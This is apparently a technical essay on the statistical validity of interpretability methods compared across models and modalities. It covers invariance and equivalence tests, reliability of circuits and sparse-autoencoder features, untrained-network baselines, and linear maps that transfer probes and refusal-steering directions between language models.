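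The construct has no natural unit either. If every value of $\eta$ doubles and every loading halves, the scores stay the same. Psychologists address this by requiring equal loadings, which gives both groups a common unit, but the test can detect only loadings that are not proportional between the groups. If all the loadings in the vision-language model are half those in the text model, the metric test passes, and the vision-language model appears to vary half as much on the construct. Such a common multiplier is plausible for interpretability scores, since raw logit differences can be larger in one model than in another. Dividing by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs removes that multiplier, but the result is in units of restored behaviour, not of the construct.

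Interpretability has an advantage over psychology because researchers can run an instrument on an untrained network with random weights, whereas psychologists cannot recruit a person with no extraversion at all. If the untrained network lacks the construct, it is a null model, and its score estimates the intercept directly. It is not a null model for some constructs, such as whether a property of the input is decodable, because a probe can decode many of these properties from random layers.

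### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity is a direct attempt to apply these ideas to interpretability. It is web documentation from May 2026 for judging claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M", and its overview names no author. It has about 27 criteria under five types of validity, and by its own account no published interpretability paper has yet satisfied all five. Under its *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, a researcher who has not tested an instrument's invariance cannot claim that a mechanism generalises across architectures. Its *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization* adds that such a claim needs a second model family (GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL count as one family), a stated rule for matching components and the result expected by chance.

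That order of work is sensible. The tests themselves are weaker, and they differ from page to page.

Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* starts from the configural, metric and scalar levels of invariance, but its practical test is whether an instrument ranks circuits in the same order under different conditions. A rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance and makes comparisons between groups valid. Between 0.7 and 0.9, only comparisons of order are valid. Below 0.7, the metric "means different things in different contexts".

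A rank correlation cannot detect unequal intercepts or unequal loadings. Suppose four circuits score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in model A, and their counterparts score 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 in model B. The rank correlation is 1. But if the circuits are equally good in both models, the score rises four times as fast in A, and the weakest circuit scores more than twice as high in B. With few circuits, small changes in order can also move the correlation into a different band. With four, swapping the top two in one model's ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, and swapping the bottom two as well lowers it to 0.6, which changes the verdict from strong invariance to none. A low correlation also doesn't prove that the instrument is faulty, because the quality of the circuits may really be ordered differently in the two models.

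*F07* also looks for prompts that work differently between groups, and treats a share above 20% as a sign of substantial non-invariance. This share doesn't reflect the size or direction of the bias. If 15 of 100 prompts each favour model A by 0.4, the average shifts by 0.06 even though the share is under the limit. If 30 prompts differ by 0.02, half in each direction, the share exceeds the limit but the average doesn't change.

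Mechanistic Validity suggests that researchers who cannot run a full invariance test subtract an untrained copy's score from each trained model's score. In its example, the untrained copies score 0.44 for GPT-2 Small and 0.29 for Pythia, a model from another family, and the trained models score 0.04 and 0.02 higher. The documentation calls these gaps directly comparable. Subtraction corrects for unequal intercepts if the untrained network is a proper null model, but it does not correct for unequal loadings. If the score rises twice as fast with the construct in GPT-2 Small as in Pythia, gaps of 0.04 and 0.02 reflect the same amount of the construct.

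The remaining rules are easier to pass with imprecise measurements. In Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity*, an instrument passes if its scores on matched circuits from one model family differ by no more than their standard deviation across seeds. A difference of 0.12 passes when that standard deviation is 0.15, but fails when more careful measurement reduces it to 0.05. *Criterion M2* requires a Welch ANOVA across prompt templates, to test whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. The instrument passes if p is above 0.05.

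Suppose two templates truly differ by 0.1 in their average patching effect, and the effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. The instrument passes about 86% of the time with 10 prompts per template but about 2% of the time with 200, so collecting less data makes it more likely to pass. Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, make the general point that conventional tests can never justify a claim of invariance, even when none of them is significant.

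### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter and needs data to reject it. The common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Lakens's primer *Equivalence Tests* (2017) sets out in detail:

1. Before seeing the data, choose an equivalence margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that will still count as "the same".
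2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is $-\Delta$ or lower.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is $+\Delta$ or higher.
4. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the data reject both hypotheses, usually at the 5% level.

If $d$ is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

$$t_L = \frac{d + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{d - \Delta}{\text{SE}}.$$

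Equivalence requires $t_L$ to be high enough and $t_U$ to be low enough. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

If the margin is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the observed difference is 0.03, then with 10 prompts per group the interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.22. That range includes differences larger than the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 prompts per group, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07, which is within the margin, so the groups are equivalent. With the same 200 prompts, an observed difference of 0.055 would be significantly different from zero and also significantly smaller than 0.1. An ordinary test would then lead us to reject the instrument, although the bias is too small to matter.

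*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a study that applied TOST to recordings from individual brain cells, gives an approximation that shows how much data this takes:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{(\Delta/\sigma)^2}.$$

$n$ is the number of respondents per group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the $z$ terms depend on the error rates the researcher accepts. With the margin of 0.1, an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, $n$ is about 107. Halving the margin quadruples $n$ to about 428.

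No procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, so the conclusion depends on the chosen margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, once their rating falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Interpretability has no such convention. *baymedr*, which presents software for these designs, notes that choosing the margin is a question for experts in the field, not a statistical one. A reasonable starting point is the size of the claimed difference. If a researcher wants to report that model A exceeds model B by 0.2, a bias of 0.1 in the instrument would account for half the finding, so the margin should be well below 0.1.

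Comparing the average scores of two trained models doesn't test invariance, because the models may really differ in the construct, and that difference may cancel a bias in the instrument and make the averages equal. The researcher has to compare the properties of the instrument in the two groups. To compare intercepts, the researcher scores null models from both groups. To compare loadings, the researcher makes the same known change to both models and measures how far each score moves, which is possible with planted mechanisms. For questionnaires, Jiang and colleagues describe an equivalent approach that puts a limit on how badly the equality restrictions could misfit and compares it with the largest misfit the researcher will tolerate.

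### The same error in both models

An instrument can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which swapping part of an activation between two runs changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. To find the part to swap, the researcher fits a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. Mechanistic Validity cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if this map can be any nonlinear function, IIA is close to perfect even in networks with random weights. Such an instrument would be invariant, giving nearly the same score to a text model, an audio model and untrained copies of both, but the score would reflect the flexibility of the map.

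Mechanistic Validity acknowledges this limit for its own test, which can establish that a faithfulness metric measures the same thing across contexts, but not that it measures faithfulness. Evidence for that has to come from comparing methods. The framework borrows a design from Campbell and Fiske (1959) and has several methods each measure several circuits. Two methods should agree on one circuit more closely than a single method's results agree across different circuits. If patching picks out the same heads for every task, the agreement across tasks comes from the method.

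Different instruments can also disagree. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, a weight-based classifier and a fast approximation to patching picked out almost entirely different components for the same circuit in the project behind the framework. Either method could still be invariant across models. One may be flawed, they may respond to different real properties, or "the circuit" may be too vague to measure.

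Other researchers have called for similar standards for behavioural tests of AI, which use a model's answers rather than its activations. Sühr and colleagues use Meredith's definition and treat invariance as a necessary condition for comparing people with language models on a personality or intelligence test. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want reliability and validity checks for profiles of a model's behaviour, such as how easily users can sway it. One reason for such checks is response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement. *GYROval* (2026) reports that when Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychometric questionnaires to 56 language models, response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's.

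These testers have an advantage because they can ask every respondent the same question in the same words. The definition of invariance and the need to test it carry over to patching, probes and sparse dictionaries, but the shared items do not.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends defining a capability such as reasoning by its predicted relations to tasks and to other capabilities. Borsboom's alternative is that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, partly because interpretability has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal requirement is easier to meet for the interpretability instruments themselves, because an experimenter can test how far a layer causes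 an answer by intervening on that layer. Predicted relations are still a useful check. If a layer of an audio classifier has a high patching effect for "rain", removing it should damage the recognition of rain unless another layer can take over. If recognition is undamaged and no other layer has taken over, that counts against the instrument, even if its scores agree between text and audio.

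## Checking reliability and false positives inside each model

Two models' scores can't agree more closely than each model's own scores agree across repeated measurements. If patching gives layer 12 an effect of 0.5 on one set of prompts and 0.2 on another set of the same kind, a mismatch with a second model may be only noise. A researcher therefore has to measure each model at least twice before comparing the two. The researcher also has to know what scores the method gives when there is nothing to find.

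### Reliability and the ceiling on agreement

Suppose a score $x$ is the sum of a part $t$ that would recur if the measurement were repeated and an error $e$ that would not. The reliability is the share of the variance that recurs:

$$\text{rel} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

A researcher can estimate the reliability of patching by scoring all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on two separate sets of prompts and correlating the two lists of scores. This works if the errors in the two lists are independent.

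Now compare matched components in two models. Errors in one model that are unrelated to errors in the other add nothing to the covariance between the models' scores, but they do add to the variance of both. The correlation therefore shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \cdot \text{rel}_2}.$$

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, a true correlation of 1 would be measured as √0.30, or about 0.55. Mechanistic Validity's fixed cut-off of 0.7 would reject this instrument even though it works identically in both models.

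Dividing the observed correlation by 0.55 corrects for the noise, so an observed 0.45 becomes 0.82. But the reliabilities are estimates too, and with few components the corrected value can even exceed 1. It is safer to reduce the noise. Averaging $k$ independent repeats raises the reliability to

$$\frac{k \cdot \text{rel}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{rel}},$$

so four repeats take 0.5 to 0.80 and 0.6 to 0.86, and the ceiling rises from 0.55 to 0.83.

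The formula fails if the two models share errors. When both process the same few prompts, one odd prompt can raise the measured effects of the same heads in both, which makes the observed correlation too high. Reliability also depends on how much the components' true effects vary. If the true effects have a variance of 0.04 and the errors a variance of 0.01, the reliability is 0.8. In a model whose true effects have a variance of only 0.01, with the same error variance, the reliability falls to 0.5. A reliability measured in a text model therefore can't replace one measured in an audio model.

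### How far circuits repeat

Patching the same activation on the same prompt gives the same number every time, so a reliability test has to vary the prompts or the settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 Small, prompt by prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation to patching, it often exceeded the mean. Some of this variation is probably real, because a connection can matter more on some prompts than on others. For the exact effects, averaging over 100 prompts would cut the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean.

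Much of the instability appears when researchers turn the scores into a circuit, because a tiny difference in score can move a connection across the cut-off for inclusion. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and extracted a circuit from each resample, for three language models and three tasks. The average overlap was 0.561, equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections sharing about 72. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling may give lower overlap partly because each resample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals. The two Llama models, with about a billion parameters each, gave more variable circuits than GPT-2 Small, so reliability differs even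 between text models.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the test's settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already listed six choices involved in such a test, such as which token positions to replace and with what values. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. One choice is whether to denoise the circuit (restore its clean activations) or to noise everything outside it. The same circuit can get different scores from these two tests because denoising also lets clean signals travel along connections outside the circuit, while noising those connections prevents this. Miller and colleagues concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the test.

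Méloux and colleagues found the same sensitivity when extracting circuits. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, they changed how the method averages over prompts and which values it patches in. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. Because the circuits differed in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. Yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

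More prompts won't necessarily decide between such circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested two candidate algorithms for XOR by swapping activations between runs, and found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto the neurons that passed the test perfectly. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that the criteria don't single out one answer, however much data there is. If a text model and an image model each have dozens of perfect circuits, a search can find a different circuit in each even when both models compute the answer in the same way.

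The rule for comparing circuits can also create agreement between them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 415.7 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In one example, the model has to prove "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. The rules of proof stay the same while names and irrelevant premises vary, so a difference between circuits can't come from a change of task.

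Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary version of the model with one in which 75% of the weights were held at zero. On successful proofs, the overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each was 0.666, or roughly eight heads in common. But many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the models or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. On near misses it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

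Groups of connections overlapped by 0.163 between the two models, against 0.155 for random groups drawn according to their scores. Two extractions of the circuit from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model, so repeated extractions need a chance baseline too. Some coarser results did hold up. Sheng and Fu trained the models from three different starting points, and repeated extractions agreed on which starting point led to the largest circuits. This supports a claim about circuit size but doesn't show that two models use the same components.

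### How far SAE features recur

SAEs start from random weights, so the simplest reliability check is to train another one with a new random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this with the same model and the same data in the same order. It paired the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The two SAEs shared 42% of their features when each had 32,768 features and was trained on the language model Pythia 160M, but only 30% when each had 131,072 features and was trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

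These shares set a ceiling on cross-model matches, much as reliability does. If 35% of a Pythia SAE's features have a match in another model, the natural benchmark is 42%, not 100%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each feature recurs. They matched features by decoder direction only, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's, and found that the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. Training on as many as 10 billion tokens reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%.

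The share of unstable features depends on the training recipe and the model. An SAE trained with the standard penalty on the size of the code had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed less of the variance than one that keeps the 64 largest entries (83 to 86%, against 89%). The same change to the recipe can also have opposite effects in different models. At layer 7, making the dictionary four times as large lowered the unstable share from 8.0 to 5.1% in GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2 to 46.8% in Pythia 160M. Using the same recipe in two models therefore doesn't guarantee the same reliability, and dictionaries for audio models need their own seed checks.

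An unstable feature may still reflect real structure in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same low-dimensional part of the activation space. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions, so only the plane recurs. A researcher can therefore compare whole subspaces or only the stable features. The second option changes what is being compared, because it drops many features that respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and in 11% of those of stable ones.

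A feature can also recur in every SAE and still miss many of the inputs it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth.

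Bad imitations don't seem to explain the misses. Human raters judged that 79% of the imitations that failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Tian and colleagues first removed features that were rare or stopped responding when the passage was shortened. This excluded most features in an SAE this large, so the true share of insensitive features could be higher or lower.

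Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. If a researcher uses a wider SAE for the image model than for the text model, a concept may seem rarer in the images only because its feature misses more of the images that contain it.

### What the methods find in untrained networks

High reliability doesn't rule out false positives, since a method can return the same wrong answer every time. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time, which tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, a text model, with random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. One likely reason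 is that each word still has its own vector in a random network, so a probe can pick up words such as "terrible". Researchers also use control tasks with arbitrary labels to test how much a probe can learn by itself.

The most detailed tests of this kind concern SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. They also ran a trained model on noise, replacing each word with a new random vector every time it appeared.

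For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the scores for noise stayed near chance. Reconstruction was also often similar between the trained and randomised versions.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Suppose an input is a sparse mixture of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is still a sparse mixture with the same $z$, so the SAE can recover $z$ even though the network has learned nothing. If so, the features are real, but they describe the input rather than a learned computation. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high interpretability scores don't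 prove that SAEs on trained models find learned features, not that these SAEs fail to find them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the SAE. They froze either the decoder directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a less strict version, the decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with their starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. The table combines their results with those of the other two groups.

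| Score | Trained model against random model | Trained SAE against partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of descriptions | Nearly equal in the largest Pythia model; a wider gap in small ones | 0.90 against 0.88 (soft); with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features exceed 0.7 |
| Explained variance | Often similar | 0.85 against 0.79 (soft) and 0.58 to 0.60 (frozen) |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | Not tested | 0.70 against 0.70 (frozen decoder) and 0.65 (frozen encoder) |
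| Editing one fact without changing others | Not tested | About 0.73 against 0.57 to 0.63 (frozen) |
| Recurrence across seeds | Large gap in GPT-2 | Not tested |
| Variety of words that activate a feature | Higher in the trained model, and rising with depth | Not tested |

Korznikov and colleagues' main result, that their baselines match trained SAEs, depends heavily on the soft version, which is a weak null model because it can still learn a lot. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that start. An untrained direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.02. Reconstruction and fact editing do separate trained SAEs from the fully frozen versions, but prediction from a single feature hardly does. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

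Recurrence across seeds is the most convincing of these scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds, although the automatic descriptions could still score well. The variety of activating words is useful only alongside interpretability, because the pure-noise control also had high variety.

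### Why each group needs its own null

An interpretability method's score on an untrained network is its floor, which varies between networks. Heap and colleagues found lower interpretability scores for small randomised models than for large ones. They also cite earlier work in which the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer transformers well, and work on chess models in which SAEs found far more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They attribute the high floor in text to language already being sparse, with words that recur as identical tokens. Patches of photographs and slices of recordings rarely recur exactly, so there is no reason to expect the same floor for images or audio.

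Suppose features score 0.75 in a text model and 0.65 in an audio model, while untrained copies of those models score 0.70 and 0.50. The text model has the higher raw score, but it exceeds its untrained copy by only 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the audio model. Subtracting the text model's untrained score from both would give the audio model −0.05.

The null model should also match the claim being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to full randomisation, including resetting a single block and using a partly trained checkpoint. In a vision-language model, randomising only the image encoder tests whether a result depends on learned vision, while randomising the whole model tests whether it depends on any learning. Full randomisation should keep the weights at their trained scale, because Heap and colleagues found that randomised models with matched weight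 scales behaved more like trained models than models at initialisation did.

Patching needs additional nulls because an untrained network has no behaviour to restore. If its logit difference is 0.02 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.03 in the patched run, the normalised effect is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, a large score produced by noise. The researcher should report raw logit differences for the untrained copy and, in the trained model, also patch an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same type. Another null patches between two prompts that differ in wording but have the same answer, and measures the raw effect on the usual logit difference.

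Most of the noise in probe results comes from the choice of examples. With 300 test examples and two equally common labels, guessing gives an accuracy between 44% and 56% in 95% of cases. If twelve layers are probed and only the best is reported, its accuracy will exceed 56% by luck fairly often, so the null distribution must also use the best accuracy across those layers.

A reasonable minimum for each model in a comparison includes 100 resamples for circuits and five training seeds for SAEs. Méloux and colleagues recommend the 100 resamples and tentatively suggest requiring that circuits overlap by at least 0.8 on average. Using five seeds is a compromise between computation and precision, and gives ten pairs of SAEs to compare.

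| Method | Repeats | Nulls |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 100 resamples of the prompts; one new set of prompts; one other way of corrupting them; random tie-breaking if the result is a circuit | Random components of the same type and number; prompt pairs with the same answer; raw effects in an untrained copy |
| Probing | Several splits into training and test examples; one new labelled dataset; new seeds if the probe's training is random | The same probe, with the same choice of layers, on an untrained copy; shuffled or arbitrary labels |
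| Sparse autoencoders | Five seeds with the same data and settings; a sensitivity test for every feature that the claim names | The same recipe on an untrained copy with weights of matched size; an SAE with a fully frozen decoder |

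## Matching inputs, positions and activation spaces

Repeatable scores within each model don't determine which measurements to compare between models. Two text models can process the same sentence and answer in the same vocabulary. To compare a text model with an image model, the researcher has to choose matching inputs, positions, layers and outcomes, and each choice can create or hide a difference.

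### Paired inputs

The usual substitute for a shared input is a pair of inputs with the same content, such as a caption and a photograph or a transcript and a recording, but no pair matches completely. The caption "a dog on a beach" leaves out the dog's colour and the light. A transcript leaves out the speaker's voice, pace and mood, and adds punctuation that the recording lacks.

In probing, content found in only one modality distorts the comparison when it predicts the label. If most photographs of dogs have grass in the background, an image probe for "dog" can rely on the grass, while the text probe has no such cue. Patching needs two inputs in each modality that differ in one respect, such as the captions "The car is red" and "The car is blue", and a photograph of a red car and a copy edited to make the car blue. The captions differ by one word, but the images differ by thousands of pixels,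 including reflections. Patching between two different photographs of red cars estimates how much such extra changes contribute to the effect. Speech is easier to control because a synthesiser can read both sentences in the same voice, though the recordings will sound less natural.

The method also has to work on each of the systems being compared. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examines probes trained on one of 17 languages and tested on another. Accuracy fell as the languages' grammars became more different (r = −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs). Some of this decline may come from poor probes rather than less similar representations, because in four languages the probe was at or below chance even in its own language, and probes were generally worse in the languages most unlike the rest (r = −0.74).

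### Units

Text models process tokens, image transformers process square patches, speech models process frames lasting a few hundredths of a second, and forecasting models process time steps. A caption may have one token for "dog" while the dog in the photograph covers 40 patches. If replacing the activations at all 40 patches has an effect of 1, and the patches contribute equally and their effects add up, replacing the activations at one patch has an effect of only 0.025.

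Matching units by content is better. The token "dog" corresponds to all the patches inside the dog's outline, and a written word to all the frames between the start and end of the spoken word. At 50 frames per second, a word lasting 0.4 seconds covers 20 frames. A large region carries more incidental information than a single token, so the null should be a random region of the same size.

A feature's average activation depends on how many tokens or patches the average covers. A feature with an activation of 5 on one of 10 tokens and zero on the rest averages 0.5, but with the same activation on one of 200 patches it averages 0.025. Averaging only over the matched region avoids most of this dilution. Taking the maximum also avoids it, but a maximum over 200 patches is more likely to pick up a chance peak than a maximum over 10 tokens.

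### Layers

The simplest rule matches layers by relative depth, so layer 12 of 24 goes with layer 20 of 40. Researchers can also match layers by similarity, with an index such as CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compared these rules on 42 ordered pairs of text models. They predicted one model's activations from the other's and measured how often the true activation was the nearest neighbour of the prediction. When they predicted larger models from smaller ones, the rate was 69% with relative depth, 57% with layers weighted by CKA, and 81% with weights learned by a small network. The learned weights blended several neighbouring source layers for each target layer, and keeping only the best layer made the predictions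 worse. A layer in one text model therefore seems to have no exact counterpart in another, although relative depth is a reasonable first guess.

Relative depth can still fail badly for a particular mechanism. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied refusal directions, which make a chat model refuse requests when an experimenter adds them to the residual stream. They tried each model's own direction at three depths and several strengths:

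| Model | Highest refusal rate at a quarter of the depth | At half | At three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of these depths works in both models, so Armstrong and colleagues matched by function, using half depth for most models and three-quarters depth for Qwen2.5-72B. Picking the best layer in each model biases scores upward, so the researcher should pick it on separate data. A researcher who matches by function also can't claim that the two models perform that function at the same depth.

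### Outcomes

Logit differences have the same unit in any model that ends in a softmax, whether the outputs are "Paris" and "Rome" or the sound classes "rain" and "vacuum cleaner". But an overconfident model still shows larger differences, so the researcher should also report the normalised patching effect. If a forecasting model has no logits, the researcher can divide the shift in the forecast by the gap between the clean and corrupted forecasts.

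Accuracies need to be corrected for guessing, using (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 with two possible answers and 0.67 with four.

### Learned maps between activation spaces

A probe or a steering direction is a vector in one model's activation space. As the example of the rotated residual stream showed, it can be useless in another model that computes the same thing. A learned map translates between the two spaces. The researcher runs both models on the same prompts, stores the source model's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target model's as the rows of $Y$, and subtracts the column averages. Ridge regression then gives

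$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

which makes $XW$ close to $Y$ while $\lambda$ penalises large weights. If a tool $\delta$ is the difference between two average activations, the carried tool is $\delta W$. Any constant in the map cancels in the subtraction. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless gives a formula that adds the constant to the steering vector, which pushes every carried vector the same way whatever its concept.

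Results with such maps have varied. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that one linear map works across concepts. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors transferred from one model made another answer in some languages but not others, and worked less well for formatting instructions.

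Some pairs of models may not need a map between their activation spaces. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues took steering vectors from text-only models and used them successfully in the multimodal models built on those models.

### How much of a tool carries over

Armstrong and colleagues tested what makes a map succeed. They used 11 instruction-tuned text models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools: a refusal direction, a direction that scores how correct an answer is, and a sentiment probe. The labels came only from the source model. Their measure is

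$$\text{recovery} = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the outcome without the tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the outcome with the target's own tool, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ the outcome with the carried one. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 52% with its own direction and 27% with a carried direction, recovery is 25 / 50, or 50%.

The formula breaks down when the target's own tool has little effect. Armstrong and colleagues therefore dropped Mistral-7B as a refusal target, because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. This left 100 pairs for refusal. They likewise dropped two small models as targets on ARC, a set of science questions.

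| Map fitted on | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts alone | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems alone | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
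| Control: random source direction, map from ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The last column gives plain accuracy, which averaged 89.5% for the targets' own probes. A negative recovery means the tool's answers were worse than those selected using the model's own probabilities.

For refusal, the task prompts were harmful and harmless instructions. Using 16 of each was enough to recover 102% on average, though the weakest of 500 runs recovered only 44%. The ARC result shows that the prompts must closely match the tool's inputs. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer.

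### The coverage score

A map can learn only about directions along which its training prompts differ. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score,

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X.$$

Multiplying by $S$ shrinks the tool most along the directions where the prompts vary least. Suppose the tool is (0.6, 0.8), and the prompts vary a lot along the first axis and not at all along the second. Then $\delta S$ is about (0.6, 0) and $c$ is about 0.6. The map drops the larger component of the tool because the prompts provide no information about that axis.

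Armstrong and colleagues proved that, if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's (plus random noise) on all the prompts involved, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With $\kappa = 1$, the coverage of 0.6 in the example allows an angle of up to 53 degrees, and a coverage of 0.995 allows less than 6 degrees.

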